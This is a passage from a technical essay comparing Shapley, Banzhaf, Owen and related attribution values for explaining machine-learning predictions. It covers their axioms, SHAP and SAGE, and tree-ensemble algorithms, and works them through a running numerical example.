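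Biccari and colleagues extend the argument to models with several outputs, such as a classifier that returns a probability for each of ten diseases. They prove that the axioms, applied to vectors of worths, require a separate Shapley value for each output, so a rule that shifts credit between diseases must break an axiom. This is fairly unsurprising, since the unanimity proof works unchanged if each dividend is a vector instead of a number. But it shows that the common practice among SHAP users of explaining each output separately follows from the axioms.

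### What remains when an axiom goes

Dropping axioms shows how much each one contributes. Gevaert and Saeys arrange the resulting classes of values in a taxonomy taken largely from Weber's *Probabilistic values for games* (1988). The taxonomy uses two further axioms, monotonicity and anonymity. Monotonicity requires that no player gets a negative score in a game where adding players to a coalition never lowers its worth. Anonymity, which is slightly stronger than symmetry, requires that relabelling the players only relabels their scores.

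| Class | Axioms | Form of the score | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear values | Linearity | Any weighted sum of worths | Mean worth of a player's coalitions |
| Marginal-contribution values | Linearity, null player | Any weighted sum of marginal contributions | Twice the leave-one-out score |
| Probabilistic values | Linearity, dummy player, monotonicity | Weighted average of marginal contributions | Leave-one-out for player 1, alone scores for the others |
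| Semivalues | The axioms of probabilistic values, and anonymity | Weighted average whose weights depend only on coalition size | Leave-one-out, alone scores, Banzhaf value |
| Random-order values | The axioms of probabilistic values, and efficiency | Average over orderings, with any probabilities | Contributions in one fixed ordering |
| Shapley value | The axioms of probabilistic values, anonymity and efficiency | Average over orderings, with equal probabilities | SHAP, SAGE |

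The Shapley value is the only probabilistic value that is both a semivalue and a random-order value. Neither class contains the other. Leave-one-out scores are a semivalue that treats players alike, but they generally don't sum to the full coalition's payoff. Marginal contributions computed in one fixed order are a random-order value and do sum to that payoff, but they depend on each player's position in the order.

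A short calculation shows how efficiency picks out one semivalue. Let p(s) be the weight on a contribution to a coalition of size s. Take a game in which one coalition of k players, smaller than N, is worth 1 and every other coalition is worth 0. Each of the k members completes that coalition and gets p(k − 1). Each of the n − k outsiders spoils it by joining and gets −p(k). Because v(N) is 0, the scores must cancel:

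k · p(k − 1) = (n − k) · p(k)

If N is the only coalition worth 1, the condition is n · p(n − 1) = 1. For four players this gives p(3) = 1/4, then p(2) = 1/12, p(1) = 1/12 and p(0) = 1/4, which are the Shapley weights.

Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1979), in *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, describe the semivalues in another way, for rules that apply to player sets of every size. A number t between 0 and 1 is drawn from a probability distribution, and every other player joins a coalition independently with probability t. Player i's value is its expected marginal contribution to that coalition. Each distribution of t gives a different semivalue, and every semivalue arises this way. A uniform distribution gives the Shapley value. Fixing t at 1/2 gives the Banzhaf value, while t = 1 gives leave-one-out scores and t = 0 gives alone scores.

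Efficiency is thus the axiom that separates the Shapley value from the values most similar to it, and whether to require it depends on what the attributions are for. Weber calls efficiency natural for dividing wealth fairly among players, but sees no reason why the players' own assessments of their prospects should add up to the total. There is good reason to require efficiency if the attributions are meant to be shares of a prediction, but the requirement needs a separate argument if they are meant to show how strongly a feature can influence the prediction.

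### Young's argument from monotonicity

Rescaling scores to make them efficient can misstate what a feature contributes. In the running example, the leave-one-out scores sum to 39.5 instead of 15.5. Multiplying them by 15.5/39.5 gives about 4.71 for each of the first three features and 1.37 for feature 4, although feature 4 always adds exactly 3.5. If the model's product term doubles, the rescaled score of feature 4 falls to 1.27, even though its contribution has not changed.

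The economist H. Peyton Young turned this kind of complaint into an axiom, which he calls strong monotonicity. If player i's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in one game as in another with the same players, then i's score must be at least as large in the first game as in the second. Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value without Linearity*, proves that the Shapley value is the only symmetric and efficient value that satisfies this axiom. The theorem assumes neither linearity nor the null-player axiom.

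The condition implies that a player with the same marginal contributions in two games gets the same score in both. In a game where every coalition is worth 0, symmetry and efficiency give everyone 0, so null players get 0 in every game. Induction on the number of non-zero dividends then shows that the score is the Shapley value. If some group with a non-zero dividend does not include player i, deleting that dividend leaves i's marginal contributions unchanged. Player i therefore gets the same score as in a game with one fewer non-zero dividend, where the score is already known to be the Shapley value. The players who belong to every group with a non-zero dividend are symmetric, so they get equal scores, which efficiency determines. In the running example, deleting the dividend of feature 4 leaves 12 to split equally among features 1, 2 and 3, so each gets 4.

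Young's own proof is more roundabout because it uses only superadditive games, in which two separate coalitions never lose worth by merging. Feature attribution needs the general version because redundant features, such as those in the earlier example of max(x1, x2), lose worth by merging.

This is arguably a better foundation for explanations than Shapley's original axioms. Linearity is a condition on sums of games, which users of a model rarely think about. Strong monotonicity rules out a problem they might notice, where a feature's score goes down even though a new version of the model relies more on that feature in every context.

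### From regression to SHAP

The Shapley value entered data analysis through a problem in regression. When predictors are correlated, the fitted coefficients are unreliable, and a useful predictor can appear to reduce R², the share of the outcome's variance that the model explains. Lipovetsky and Conklin (2001), in *Analysis of regression in game theory approach*, use the Shapley value to measure the relative importance of such predictors. If two columns hold the same measurement and either one alone gives an R² of 0.8, dropping one leaves R² unchanged, but the Shapley value gives each 0.4. People seem to reach the idea of averaging over the orders in which predictors enter the model without game theory. Chevan and Sutherland divided R² this way in 1991 without recognising the Shapley value, and Stufken pointed out the identity a year later.

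Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, applied the Shapley value to single predictions of a classifier. Their scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the expected output. The number of feature subsets doubles with each added feature, so they sampled terms instead of computing them all. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), a forerunner of SHAP, extended their approach to other explanation methods.

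SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, made the value popular in machine learning. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat an explanation as a simple model in its own right:

g(z) = φ_0 + Σ φ_i · z_i

where z_i is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is missing. They found that six existing methods produce explanations of this form. Three of them already used the Shapley value. The others were LIME and two methods that pass scores backwards through a neural network, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation. Lundberg and Lee then ask for three properties:

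- **Local accuracy:** with all features present, g equals the prediction f(x). If φ_0 is the output with every feature removed, this is efficiency.
- **Missingness:** a feature that is absent from the input being explained gets 0.
- **Consistency:** if a model changes so that a feature's contribution rises or stays the same whatever other features are present, its score must not fall.

Consistency in this sense is Young's strong monotonicity applied to two models, as *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg and colleagues, 2019) also notes. Gevaert and Saeys use the word for a different requirement, which they define through features that change nothing. Lundberg and Lee conclude from Young's theorem that only the Shapley value has all three properties, and that LIME and DeepLIFT must therefore violate local accuracy or consistency wherever they differ from it.

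They omit Young's remaining axiom, symmetry, as redundant in their setting, but the properties as they word them do not imply it. For example, if f = x1·x2 is explained at (1, 1) with a baseline of 0, and feature 1 is always added before feature 2, the scores are 0 and 1, which sum to the prediction. Each score is the feature's contribution to a fixed coalition, so it cannot fall when all the feature's contributions rise, and a missing feature still gets 0. This rule therefore has all three properties, but the Shapley value gives 1/2 and 1/2. The theorem holds if symmetry is added. Few users of SHAP would object to that, but the argument then depends on equal treatment as much as on consistency.

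Lundberg and Lee also tested whether people find the value natural. They asked participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to divide credit in two problems. In the first, a sickness score is 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 otherwise. Thirty people divided a score of 2 between the two symptoms, for which the Shapley values are 1 and 1. In the second, three men answer 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, and the group earns $1 for each correct answer by its best scorer. Fifty-two people divided the $5 among the men, for whom the Shapley values are 3, 2 and 0. The most common answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT.

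This evidence is modest, because the second problem is about dividing money, where people already have ideas of fairness, and neither problem required anyone to understand a real model. The sickness score also shows that the right attribution depends on the question. Removing either symptom raises the score from 2 to 5, so both leave-one-out scores are −3. A doctor who wants to know how curing the cough would change this score needs the −3, not the Shapley value of 1.

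### The regression behind Kernel SHAP

LIME's designers chose the weights of its linear fit heuristically. Lundberg and Lee derived the weights for which the fitted coefficients are the Shapley values. For a coalition S that is neither empty nor complete, the weight is

π(S) = (n − 1) / (C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|))

where C(n, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. For the empty and the full coalition the formula divides by zero. The weight there counts as infinite, which forces the fit to be exact: φ_0 must equal the output with everything removed, and the scores must sum to the difference between the full prediction and φ_0. There is no penalty term.

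With four features, coalitions of one or three features have weight 1/4 and pairs have weight 1/8. In the running example, φ_0 is 0 and the coefficients must sum to 15.5. Features 1, 2 and 3 share one coefficient b by symmetry, so feature 4 gets 15.5 − 3b, and the weighted sum of squared errors depends only on b. Its derivative is 18b − 72, so the sum is smallest at b = 4, and feature 4 gets 15.5 − 12 = 3.5.

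The smallest and largest coalitions carry the most weight because they show most clearly what one feature does, either nearly alone or alongside nearly all the others. *Shapley values* (Covert and Lee, 2022) describes SHAP as a special case of LIME that suggests a principled way to choose LIME's weights. Lundberg and Lee acknowledge that Charnes and colleagues had published an equivalent minimisation problem in econometrics in 1988. Its use for explanation was new, and it lets an analyst estimate all the scores together from a sample of coalitions. This method, called Kernel SHAP, works with any model that returns outputs, but sampling introduces error. Faster exact algorithms exist for some models, such as TreeSHAP for decision trees.

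For a linear model with independent features, the SHAP score of feature i is its coefficient times the amount by which x_i exceeds its average, so no sampling is necessary. A feature at its average gets 0, which is what most analysts would expect from a linear formula.

### SAGE and the loss over a dataset

Nothing in the axioms restricts the worth to a single prediction. Covert, Lundberg and Lee, in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020), apply the Shapley value to a model's accuracy over a whole dataset. In their method, SAGE, the worth of a set of features is the reduction in average loss that they bring:

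v(S) = E[loss of the mean prediction] − E[loss of the prediction from the features in S]

The SAGE scores add up to the model's total predictive power. By linearity, a feature's SAGE score can also be read as the average, over the data, of its Shapley value for the loss on each prediction.

A simple case shows SAGE's advantage over retraining without a feature and over training on one feature at a time. Let x1 and x2 be independent and each equally likely to be 1 or −1, let the outcome be x1·x2, and let the model predict it perfectly. Without any features the mean squared error is 1. Either feature alone leaves it at 1, and both together reduce it to 0. Training on one feature at a time therefore gives each feature a score of 0, retraining without a feature gives each a score of 1, and SAGE gives each a score of 1/2.

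Covert and colleagues define SAGE with conditional removal, and several of its properties depend on that choice. Replacing gene counts with their logarithms leaves the scores unchanged if the model undoes the transformation. If the model is optimal and the loss is cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicted probabilities, v(S) is the information that the features in S carry about the outcome. Conditional removal also means that a feature the model does not use can get a positive score. Covert and colleagues consider this desirable in some cases, but it makes SAGE a poor test of which columns a model uses. In practice they sample missing features from their marginal distribution, so the scores reflect the model's mechanism more and the information in the features less.

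### Unique for a given game

The uniqueness theorem applies to a given game, so someone must first define the game by choosing a removal rule and the model behaviour to explain. Lundberg and Lee state their theorem for a given mapping from present features to model inputs, and Sarpong and Commey stress that the theorem leaves the consequential choice of mapping open. Gevaert and Saeys observe that several methods can satisfy the same axioms that supposedly only one method satisfies, and still contradict one another.

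Changing the baseline in the running example is enough to produce such a conflict. Suppose that removing any of the first three features sets it to 1 instead of 0. The Shapley value then splits each single, pair and triple term of the product equally among the features in that term. Feature 1 gets 1 + 1/2 + 2/2 + 2/3, or about 3.17.

| Baseline of features 1, 2 and 3 | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Total |
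|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 | 15.5 |
| 1 | 3.17 | 3.17 | 4.67 | 3.5 | 14.5 |

Feature 3 ties with features 1 and 2 under one baseline and ranks above them under the other. The total falls by 1 because the model now returns 1 with every feature removed. Both rows are Shapley values and satisfy every axiom. The name SHAP is similarly ambiguous. Lundberg and Lee define it with conditional removal, but Kernel SHAP uses marginal removal by default, and researchers disagree about which is right.

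A defender can rightly reply that choosing a game means choosing a question, and that the axioms guarantee a fair answer only to the question chosen. The Banzhaf value and leave-one-out scores also need a game, so the objection gives no reason to prefer them. But it does limit an analyst to calling a set of scores the only fair division of this difference under this removal rule, not the only fair explanation of the prediction. Most of the disagreement between the two rows of the table comes from the choice of game, which the axioms do not cover.

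### Giving up symmetry for a causal order

Some critics accept that the credit should be divided completely but reject equal treatment. Suppose a person's age exactly determines their work experience in a dataset, and a salary model uses only experience. Under conditional removal, either feature reveals the other, so age alone, experience alone and both together have the same worth, say 6. The Shapley value gives each feature 3. If age causes experience, one could argue that age deserves all the credit, because experience only passes on age's effect.

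Asymmetric Shapley values, which Frye and colleagues proposed in 2020, allow this. They average marginal contributions only over orderings that put known causes before their effects. Age always enters first, so it gets 6 and experience gets 0. If the causal order leaves some features unranked, the average includes every ordering consistent with it.

Asymmetric Shapley values are random-order values, so the scores still sum to the whole prediction. They also keep most of the properties in Young's argument. *Marginalist and efficient values for TU games* (1999) proves that the random-order values are exactly the efficient and monotonic values that give null players 0 and depend only on a player's own marginal contributions. Requiring symmetry as well leaves only the Shapley value. Without symmetry, the analyst has to choose the orderings, which means knowing the causal order and defending it.

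Whether the result is better depends on what the explanation is for. Someone tracing a salary gap to its origins may want the score of 6 for age. Someone checking which columns the model uses would be misled, because experience gets 0 although it is the only input in the model's formula. Entering early increases a feature's credit when features are redundant, because the first to enter gets the value they share. It reduces the credit when features add value only in combination, because the last to enter gets all of that value. In the running example with the baseline of 0, requiring feature 1 to enter before features 2 and 3 changes the scores from 4, 4, 4 and 3.5 to 0, 6, 6 and 3.5.

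## The case for the Banzhaf value and other weightings

The Banzhaf value keeps symmetry but gives up efficiency, the opposite of asymmetric Shapley values. Its supporters think efficiency is the right axiom to give up. Partners in a joint venture need their shares to add up to the profit, but a model's features receive no payment. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, add that many applications use only the ranking of the scores, which stays the same when every score is multiplied by the same positive number. Their paper is about valuing training examples, but both points also apply to features.

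Supporters also object to the orderings behind the Shapley weights, since features do not enter a model one after another. In *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models*, Karczmarz, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) ask why the input (man, 40) should differ from (40, man). They cite advice from Annick Laruelle's work on voting to use the Shapley value where order matters and the Banzhaf value where it does not. This objection is weaker than it looks, because swapping two columns of a table leaves every Shapley value unchanged, and the Shapley value can be derived from axioms that do not involve orderings. The two values differ in how much weight they give each coalition.

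### Every coalition counts once

The Banzhaf value of player i in a game with n players is

β_i = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) · Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], with the sum over all coalitions S without i

There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ such coalitions, so this is the plain average of i's marginal contributions. In a vote, a marginal contribution is 1 if i's support turns a losing coalition into a winning one, and 0 otherwise. The Banzhaf value is then the probability that i casts the deciding vote when everyone else votes by tossing a fair coin. In the parliament whose parties hold three, two and one seats, where a bill needs four votes, the largest party is decisive in three of the four ways the other two can vote. Each smaller party is decisive in one of four, so the Banzhaf values are 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4. The Shapley values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The Banzhaf values add up to more than 1 because two parties can both be decisive in the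 same vote.

To score feature i, we flip a fair coin for each of the other features to choose whether to keep or remove it. The Banzhaf value of feature i is the expected change in the prediction from adding it. In the running example, f(x) = x1·x2·x3 + x4 at (2, 2, 3, 3.5) with a baseline of 0, feature 1 adds 12 if features 2 and 3 are both kept, and 0 otherwise. Both are kept with probability 1/4, so feature 1 gets 3, as do features 2 and 3 by the same calculation. Feature 4 always adds 3.5, so it gets 3.5. The scores sum to 12.5, although the full prediction is 15.5.

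The missing 3 comes from the product. A dividend d(R) reaches a member of R only if all the other members are present, which has probability 1/2^(|R|−1), so

β_i = Σ d(R)/2^(|R|−1), with the sum over all sets R that contain i

When the features in a set R have an effect only if all of them are present, the Shapley value gives each feature 1/|R| of that effect, while the Banzhaf value gives each 1/2^(|R|−1). The Banzhaf shares therefore add up to three quarters of the joint effect for three such features, and to 10/512, or about 2%, for ten.

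The choice between the Banzhaf and Shapley values determines which incomplete inputs count most. The Banzhaf value weights every coalition equally, which favors middle sizes because more coalitions have them. With 100 features, about 96% of all coalitions contain between 40 and 60 of them, so the Banzhaf value mostly describes the model on inputs with about half their features removed. The Shapley value gives each size the same total weight, so each nearly empty or nearly complete input gets far more weight than one with half its features removed.

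### Merging two players

Without efficiency there are many semivalues, but a weaker condition on sums, called 2-efficiency, singles out the Banzhaf value. If players i and j are merged into one player, so that they can join a coalition only together, the merged player's score must equal the sum of the two original scores. When features 1 and 2 merge in the running example, the product depends on only two players, so the merged player has a Banzhaf value of 12/2 = 6, which equals the original sum of 3 + 3. Its Shapley value is also 6, but the original Shapley values sum to 4 + 4 = 8, so the Shapley value is not 2-efficient.

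Gevaert and Saeys note that the Banzhaf value is the only semivalue with this property. To see why, let p(s) be the weight on a contribution to a coalition of size s, and let S be a coalition of size s without i and j. In the sum of the two scores, the worth v(S ∪ {i}) appears with weight p(s), from i joining S, and with weight −p(s + 1), from j joining S ∪ {i}. The merged game has no coalition that contains i without j, so these two terms must cancel, which requires p(s) = p(s + 1) for every s. All the weights are therefore equal. In *Can algorithmics be useful in machine learning?*, Sankowski mentions a similar result by Haller from 1994, which uses an axiom called proxy agreement.

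The property is useful when two columns of a table belong together, because the analyst can add their scores to get the score of the pair. It does not extend to larger groups. Merging features 1 and 2 raises the score of feature 3 from 3 to 6, so merging all three gives 6 + 6 = 12, whereas the original scores sum to 9. The Shapley values 4, 4 and 4 do sum to 12, because the three features do not interact with anything outside the group.

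### The best linear fit

As mentioned earlier, LIME's unpenalised fit returns Banzhaf values if all coalitions have equal weight. To see why, let s_i be 1 if feature i is present and −1 if it is absent. Over all 2ⁿ coalitions, each s_i averages 0, and so does the product of any two of them. Least squares can therefore fit each coefficient separately, and the coefficient of s_i is

c_i = the average of s_i · v(S) over all coalitions S

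This is half the difference between the mean worth of coalitions with i and that of coalitions without i. Adding the feature raises s_i by 2, so the fitted value changes by the whole difference. Pairing each S that lacks i with S ∪ {i} shows that this difference is the average marginal contribution, β_i.

The best linear fit in the running example, with z_i equal to 1 for a present feature and 0 for an absent one, is

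−3 + 3·z1 + 3·z2 + 3·z3 + 3.5·z4

The Banzhaf fit gives 9.5 for the full input, where the model returns 15.5, and −3 for the empty one, where the model returns 0. The fit behind the Shapley value, 4·z1 + 4·z2 + 4·z3 + 3.5·z4, is exact for these two inputs but worse for the coalitions in between. For features 1 and 2 alone it gives 8, although the worth is 0. Its mean squared error over all sixteen coalitions is 30, against 9 for the Banzhaf fit. So the Banzhaf value gives the better linear summary of the whole table of worths, while the Shapley value accounts exactly for the difference between the full and empty inputs.

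The coefficients c_i also have a place in Fourier analysis. Any function of n variables that take the values 1 and −1 is a weighted sum of products of those variables, and the weights are its Fourier coefficients. The coefficient for a set T is the average of v(S) times the product of s_i over all i in T. The Banzhaf value of a feature is thus twice its own Fourier coefficient. In the running example the product term expands to

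12·z1·z2·z3 = 1.5 · (1 + s1) · (1 + s2) · (1 + s3)

so each single feature, each pair and the triple has a coefficient of 1.5. The linear fit leaves out the three pairs and the triple, and its mean squared error is the sum of their squares, 4 · 1.5² = 9. An analyst can use this to check how much the scores omit. Here they capture 52% of the variance of the worths.

### What normalising repairs and what it breaks

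Raw Banzhaf values do not generally add up to the prediction. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues, 2026) describes normalising as the common remedy. This multiplies every score by v(N) and divides by the sum of the scores. In the running example the factor is 15.5/12.5 = 1.24, which gives 3.72 for each of the first three features and 4.34 for feature 4. The normalised scores add up to 15.5 and keep the same ranking.

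But a score of 4.34 for feature 4 violates the dummy axiom, just as its rescaled leave-one-out score did. The normalised value also lacks 2-efficiency, because features 1 and 2 score 7.44 in total while the merged player scores 6. The normalising factor depends on the game, so the scores are no longer linear in the worths and the representation theorem does not apply to them.

In some games the normalising factor does not exist. Suppose a model returns 1 if an odd number of its three inputs equal 1, and 0 otherwise, and we explain its prediction at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of 0. Each feature adds 1 when it joins the empty coalition or the other two features together, and subtracts 1 when it joins either of the other two alone. All three Banzhaf values are therefore 0, but the prediction is 1, so normalising would require dividing by zero. The Shapley values are 1/3 each. In other games the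 raw scores have a negative sum and the prediction is positive, so normalising reverses the sign of every score.

Van den Brink and van der Laan gave five axioms for the normalised Banzhaf value in 1998. Four of them also appear in their axioms for the Shapley value, so the two values differ only in how they treat a player who acts as a proxy for another. Sankowski, who co-wrote the study by Karczmarz and colleagues, lists these axioms and asks whether they sound strange.

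### Banzhaf and Shapley values on decision trees

Karczmarz and colleagues made the practical case for the Banzhaf value on decision trees. A decision tree sends an input left or right at each split, according to one feature, until it reaches a leaf that holds the prediction. An ensemble averages or adds the predictions of many trees. Karczmarz and colleagues removed features with the same rule as TreeSHAP. When a split uses a removed feature, the rule follows both branches and weights them by the share of the training data that went each way.

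Under this rule, a leaf's weight is the product of one factor per feature on the path to it. The factor for a missing feature is a share of the training data, and the factor for a known one is 1 or 0, depending on whether its value leads to the leaf. The Banzhaf value keeps each feature independently with probability one half, so the average of the product equals the product of the factors' averages, and the algorithm carries only one number down the tree. The Shapley weights depend on the size of the coalition, so TreeSHAP has to carry a separate number for each possible size.

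Let T be the number of trees, L the number of leaves per tree, D the depth and n the number of features. TreeSHAP's running time grows as TLD² + n. Karczmarz and colleagues reduced this to TLD + n for the Shapley value and TL + n for the Banzhaf value. The second bound is optimal up to a constant factor, because just reading the trees and writing out the scores takes that long.

They then tested whether the two values rank the features of a tree ensemble in the same order. Other researchers had proved that the two rankings agree for some voting systems. They used four datasets: Boston house prices (506 rows and 13 columns), the American health survey NHANES (8,023 and 79), health insurance customers (304,887 and 14) and flight delays (1,543,718 and 647). On each they trained a boosted ensemble of shallow trees with the XGBoost library, and one deep tree. The table gives the average number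 of swaps that turn the Shapley ranking of the top features into the Banzhaf ranking, and the time each method took. The Shapley times are for the SHAP package.

| Model | Maximum depth | Swaps, top 3 | Swaps, top 10 | Banzhaf time | Shapley time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, boosted | 6 | 0.02 | 1.05 | 0.48 s | 0.63 s |
| NHANES, boosted | 4 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 50 s | 2 min 56 s |
| Insurance, boosted | 4 | 0.02 | 0.73 | 24 s | 1 min 9 s |
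| Flights, boosted | 10 | 0.23 | 3.08 | 13 min 18 s | 1 h 50 min |
| Boston, one tree | 10 | 0.08 | 1.73 | 0.41 s | 0.41 s |
| NHANES, one tree | 40 | 0.33 | 4.33 | 3.6 s | 43 s |
| Insurance, one tree | 60 | 1.10 | 6.79 | 4 min 55 s | 30 min 55 s |
| Flights, one tree | 100 | 0.84 | 6.39 | 14 min 28 s | 5 h 9 min |

The agreement is very close for the three smaller boosted models. An average of 0.02 swaps means that the top three features and their order match for at least 98% of the predictions. The rankings of the top ten features differ a lot for the deep trees. Sankowski also reports that the sizes of the scores differ by up to 20% on average for the top features of larger models.

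In the published version, *Improved feature importance computation for tree models based on the Banzhaf value*, Karczmarz, Michalak and colleagues (2022) conclude that average importance scores over a dataset are essentially the same for the Shapley and Banzhaf values. This slightly overstates the agreement, since they note major differences for the single insurance tree in the 2021 version. Agreement on averages is also weak evidence of agreement on single predictions. They prove that if the data cover all combinations of binary features evenly, and each feature always pushes the output in the same direction, then a feature's mean absolute score is the same for every weighted average of marginal contributions. Under those conditions, even leave-one-out scores and scores for each feature alone would have the same mean absolute values as Shapley scores.

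They think numerical errors in the Shapley algorithms cause most of the disagreement on deep trees. To measure the errors, they built a tree in which only the feature at the root has any effect, so the correct scores are known. At a depth of about 50, rounding errors swamped the Shapley values, while the errors in the Banzhaf values were negligible. Even for the boosted NHANES model, whose trees have a depth of 4, different Shapley programs ranked the top ten features differently.

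This was a good reason to avoid the Shapley software of the time, but only a weak argument against the Shapley value itself. Sankowski traces the errors to a step that subtracts nearly equal numbers, and notes that a slow Shapley algorithm without this step was about as accurate as the Banzhaf one. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) has since added a fast and stable Shapley algorithm to XGBoost. The errors also make the Shapley rankings for deep trees too unreliable to confirm or refute the hypothesis. It does not hold for models in general. In the running example, feature 4 ranks first under the Banzhaf value and last under the Shapley value, because the two values discount the three-way product differently.

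### Coins with other odds

A weighted Banzhaf value keeps each of the other features with probability p instead of one half. In the running example, feature 1 gets 12·p² and feature 4 always gets 3.5. Averaging over all p from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value, which is 12/3 = 4 for feature 1, as the description of semivalues by Dubey and colleagues implies. Wettenstein and colleagues use this fact to compute Shapley values from weighted Banzhaf values at only eight settings of p. No single p makes the value efficient in every game, because a product of two features requires p = 0.5 and a product of three requires about 0.58.

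Beta Shapley, which Kwon and Zou proposed in 2021 for valuing training data, averages over p with weights given by a beta distribution. This two-parameter family includes the uniform distribution, which gives the Shapley value. Feature 1 gets 6 under the density 2p, which favours large coalitions, and 2 under the density 2(1 − p), which favours small ones.

Kwon and Zou went further in 2022 with WeightedSHAP, which chooses among several weightings supplied by the analyst. It keeps the one that does best on a performance measure the analyst also supplies, such as how quickly the output approaches the full prediction as features return in order of their scores. This makes sense if the analyst has such a goal, but a good result on the measure is then not independent evidence for the scores. Gevaert and Saeys count WeightedSHAP among the methods their theorem covers. That is right for any fixed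 weights, but if the method picks new weights for each prediction, the weights depend on the game and the scores are no longer linear in the worths.

### Features that come in groups

The Owen value, from 1977, changes the weights to account for features that belong together. The analyst sorts the features into groups, and a feature's Owen value is its average marginal contribution over the orderings in which the members of each group enter consecutively. Naudot and colleagues describe this as applying the Shapley value twice, first between the groups and then within them.

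Suppose features 1 and 2 of the running example form a group, and features 3 and 4 stand alone. The Owen value gives 6 to the group, 6 to feature 3 and 3.5 to feature 4. Features 1 and 2 split the group's 6 equally, so the four scores are 3, 3, 6 and 3.5, which sum to 15.5. Features 1 and 3 play the same part in the game but get different scores, so the Owen value violates symmetry. Whether 3 and 6 are better scores for them than 4 and 4 depends on how good the reason for the grouping is.

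Naudot and colleagues give the example of a fraud detector that uses the transaction amount, the hour, a location mismatch, a foreign IP address and VPN use. The last three describe the login environment. The Owen value gives these three signals a joint share and divides it among them. Merging them into one player would show only the joint share.

### Noise in the worths

Wang and Jia give a mathematical reason to prefer the Banzhaf value. Their players are training examples, and the worth of a coalition is the accuracy of a model trained on those examples alone. Training is partly random, so the same coalition has a different worth each time the model is trained. When they valued images from CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, in five runs with different random seeds, the rankings hardly agreed, with an average rank correlation between runs of 0.038 for the Shapley value and 0.001 for leave-one-out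 scores.

Wang and Jia measure robustness by a safety margin. A game distinguishes player i from player j by τ if, at every coalition size, adding i instead of j gives a worth that is higher by at least τ on average. The safety margin is the smallest error in the table of worths that can reverse the order of such a pair, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared errors. They prove that the Banzhaf value has the largest safety margin of all semivalues. Its margin grows in proportion to 2^(n/2), whereas the Shapley margin grows roughly in proportion to n and the leave-one-out margin does not grow. Unlike the Banzhaf value, the Shapley value puts a lot of weight on a few very small and very large coalitions, so a small error in their worths can change the order.

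The proof applies to any game, including those played by features, but noise is less often a problem for features. A trained network with a fixed baseline returns the same output every time, so its table of worths contains no noise. Noise appears if the removal rule draws random replacements or retrains the model, as LOCO does.

The theorem also covers only pairs of features that the game distinguishes at every coalition size. For such a pair, all semivalues give the same ranking when there is no noise, so the theorem cannot help decide which semivalue ranks features correctly. In the running example, feature 4 contributes more than feature 1 in small coalitions but less once features 2 and 3 are present. The theorem does not cover this pair, which is the one that the Banzhaf and Shapley values rank differently.

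Zhang and colleagues show a related effect in a classifier that predicts by a vote of the five nearest training examples. After they added randomly labeled examples far from the test points, the total Shapley value of the original examples fell by more than 25%, while the Banzhaf values did not change. In a nearly empty training set, even a distant example can be among the five nearest. The same reasoning would apply to features that affect the output only when almost everything else is missing.

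### Which index meets which principle

Naudot and colleagues compare the indices on the usual axioms and on two principles meant for explanation. Success requires at least one feature to have a non-zero score unless every worth is 0. Counterfactuality requires the sign of a feature's score to match the effect of removing that feature from the full input. Some indices satisfy these principles only in monotone games, where adding a player never lowers the worth, or in strictly monotone games, where it always raises it.

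| Index | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player | Success | Counterfactuality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | No | Yes | Yes | Strictly monotone games | All games |
| Shapley | Yes | Yes | Yes | Monotone games | Strictly monotone games |
| Banzhaf | No | Yes | Yes | Monotone games | Strictly monotone games |
| Owen | Yes | No | Yes | Monotone games | Strictly monotone games |

The Shapley and Banzhaf rows differ only in efficiency, but the two values can fail the success principle under different conditions. An efficient value, such as the Shapley value, can fail it only if v(N) is 0, since otherwise the scores have a non-zero sum. The Banzhaf value can fail it even when v(N) is not 0 and there is a difference to explain, as in the model that checks for an odd number of ones.

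### The defence of efficiency

Karczmarz and colleagues quote a reply to their own position from the inventors of integrated gradients, who regard efficiency as a basic test of whether a method has accounted for most of the output. Efficiency matters when people use the number a model returns and not just the top label, for example when a model sets insurance premiums. A customer with an above-average premium is in the same position as the loan applicant in the case for the Shapley value. Banzhaf values can leave part of the difference between the customer's premium and the average unexplained, and can leave almost all of it unexplained if the premium depends on many features in combination.

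Efficiency also helps programmers find mistakes. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) measures the numerical error of Shapley algorithms by how far the sum of the scores is from the total it should equal. Raw Banzhaf values have no such built-in total to check against.

A supporter of the Banzhaf value can answer that the missing 3 in the running example is informative. It is part of a joint effect of three features, and splitting it equally among them is a convention that hides the interaction. This point is fair, but it applies only if the analyst reports the shortfall, which a list of Banzhaf values does not include.

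Efficiency seems worth keeping for a customer's premium but matters much less for a ranking. The choice of weights still matters for a ranking, since it can change which feature comes first. Naudot and colleagues advise analysts to ask what would change under a different index before committing to one. If the top feature changes, they take that as a reason to work out what each index measures.

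## The case for reporting interactions

When several features produce an effect jointly, Banzhaf values leave part of it out and Shapley values split it among the features. An interaction index instead gives the group a separate score for the joint effect. Sarpong and Commey name protein interactions, drug combinations and language as areas where joint effects are central.

### Different models with the same scores

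The running example, f(x) = x1·x2·x3 + x4 at (2, 2, 3, 3.5) with a baseline of 0, has Shapley values of 4, 4, 4 and 3.5. So does this model, in which no feature depends on any other:

h(x) = 2·x1 + 2·x2 + (4/3)·x3 + x4

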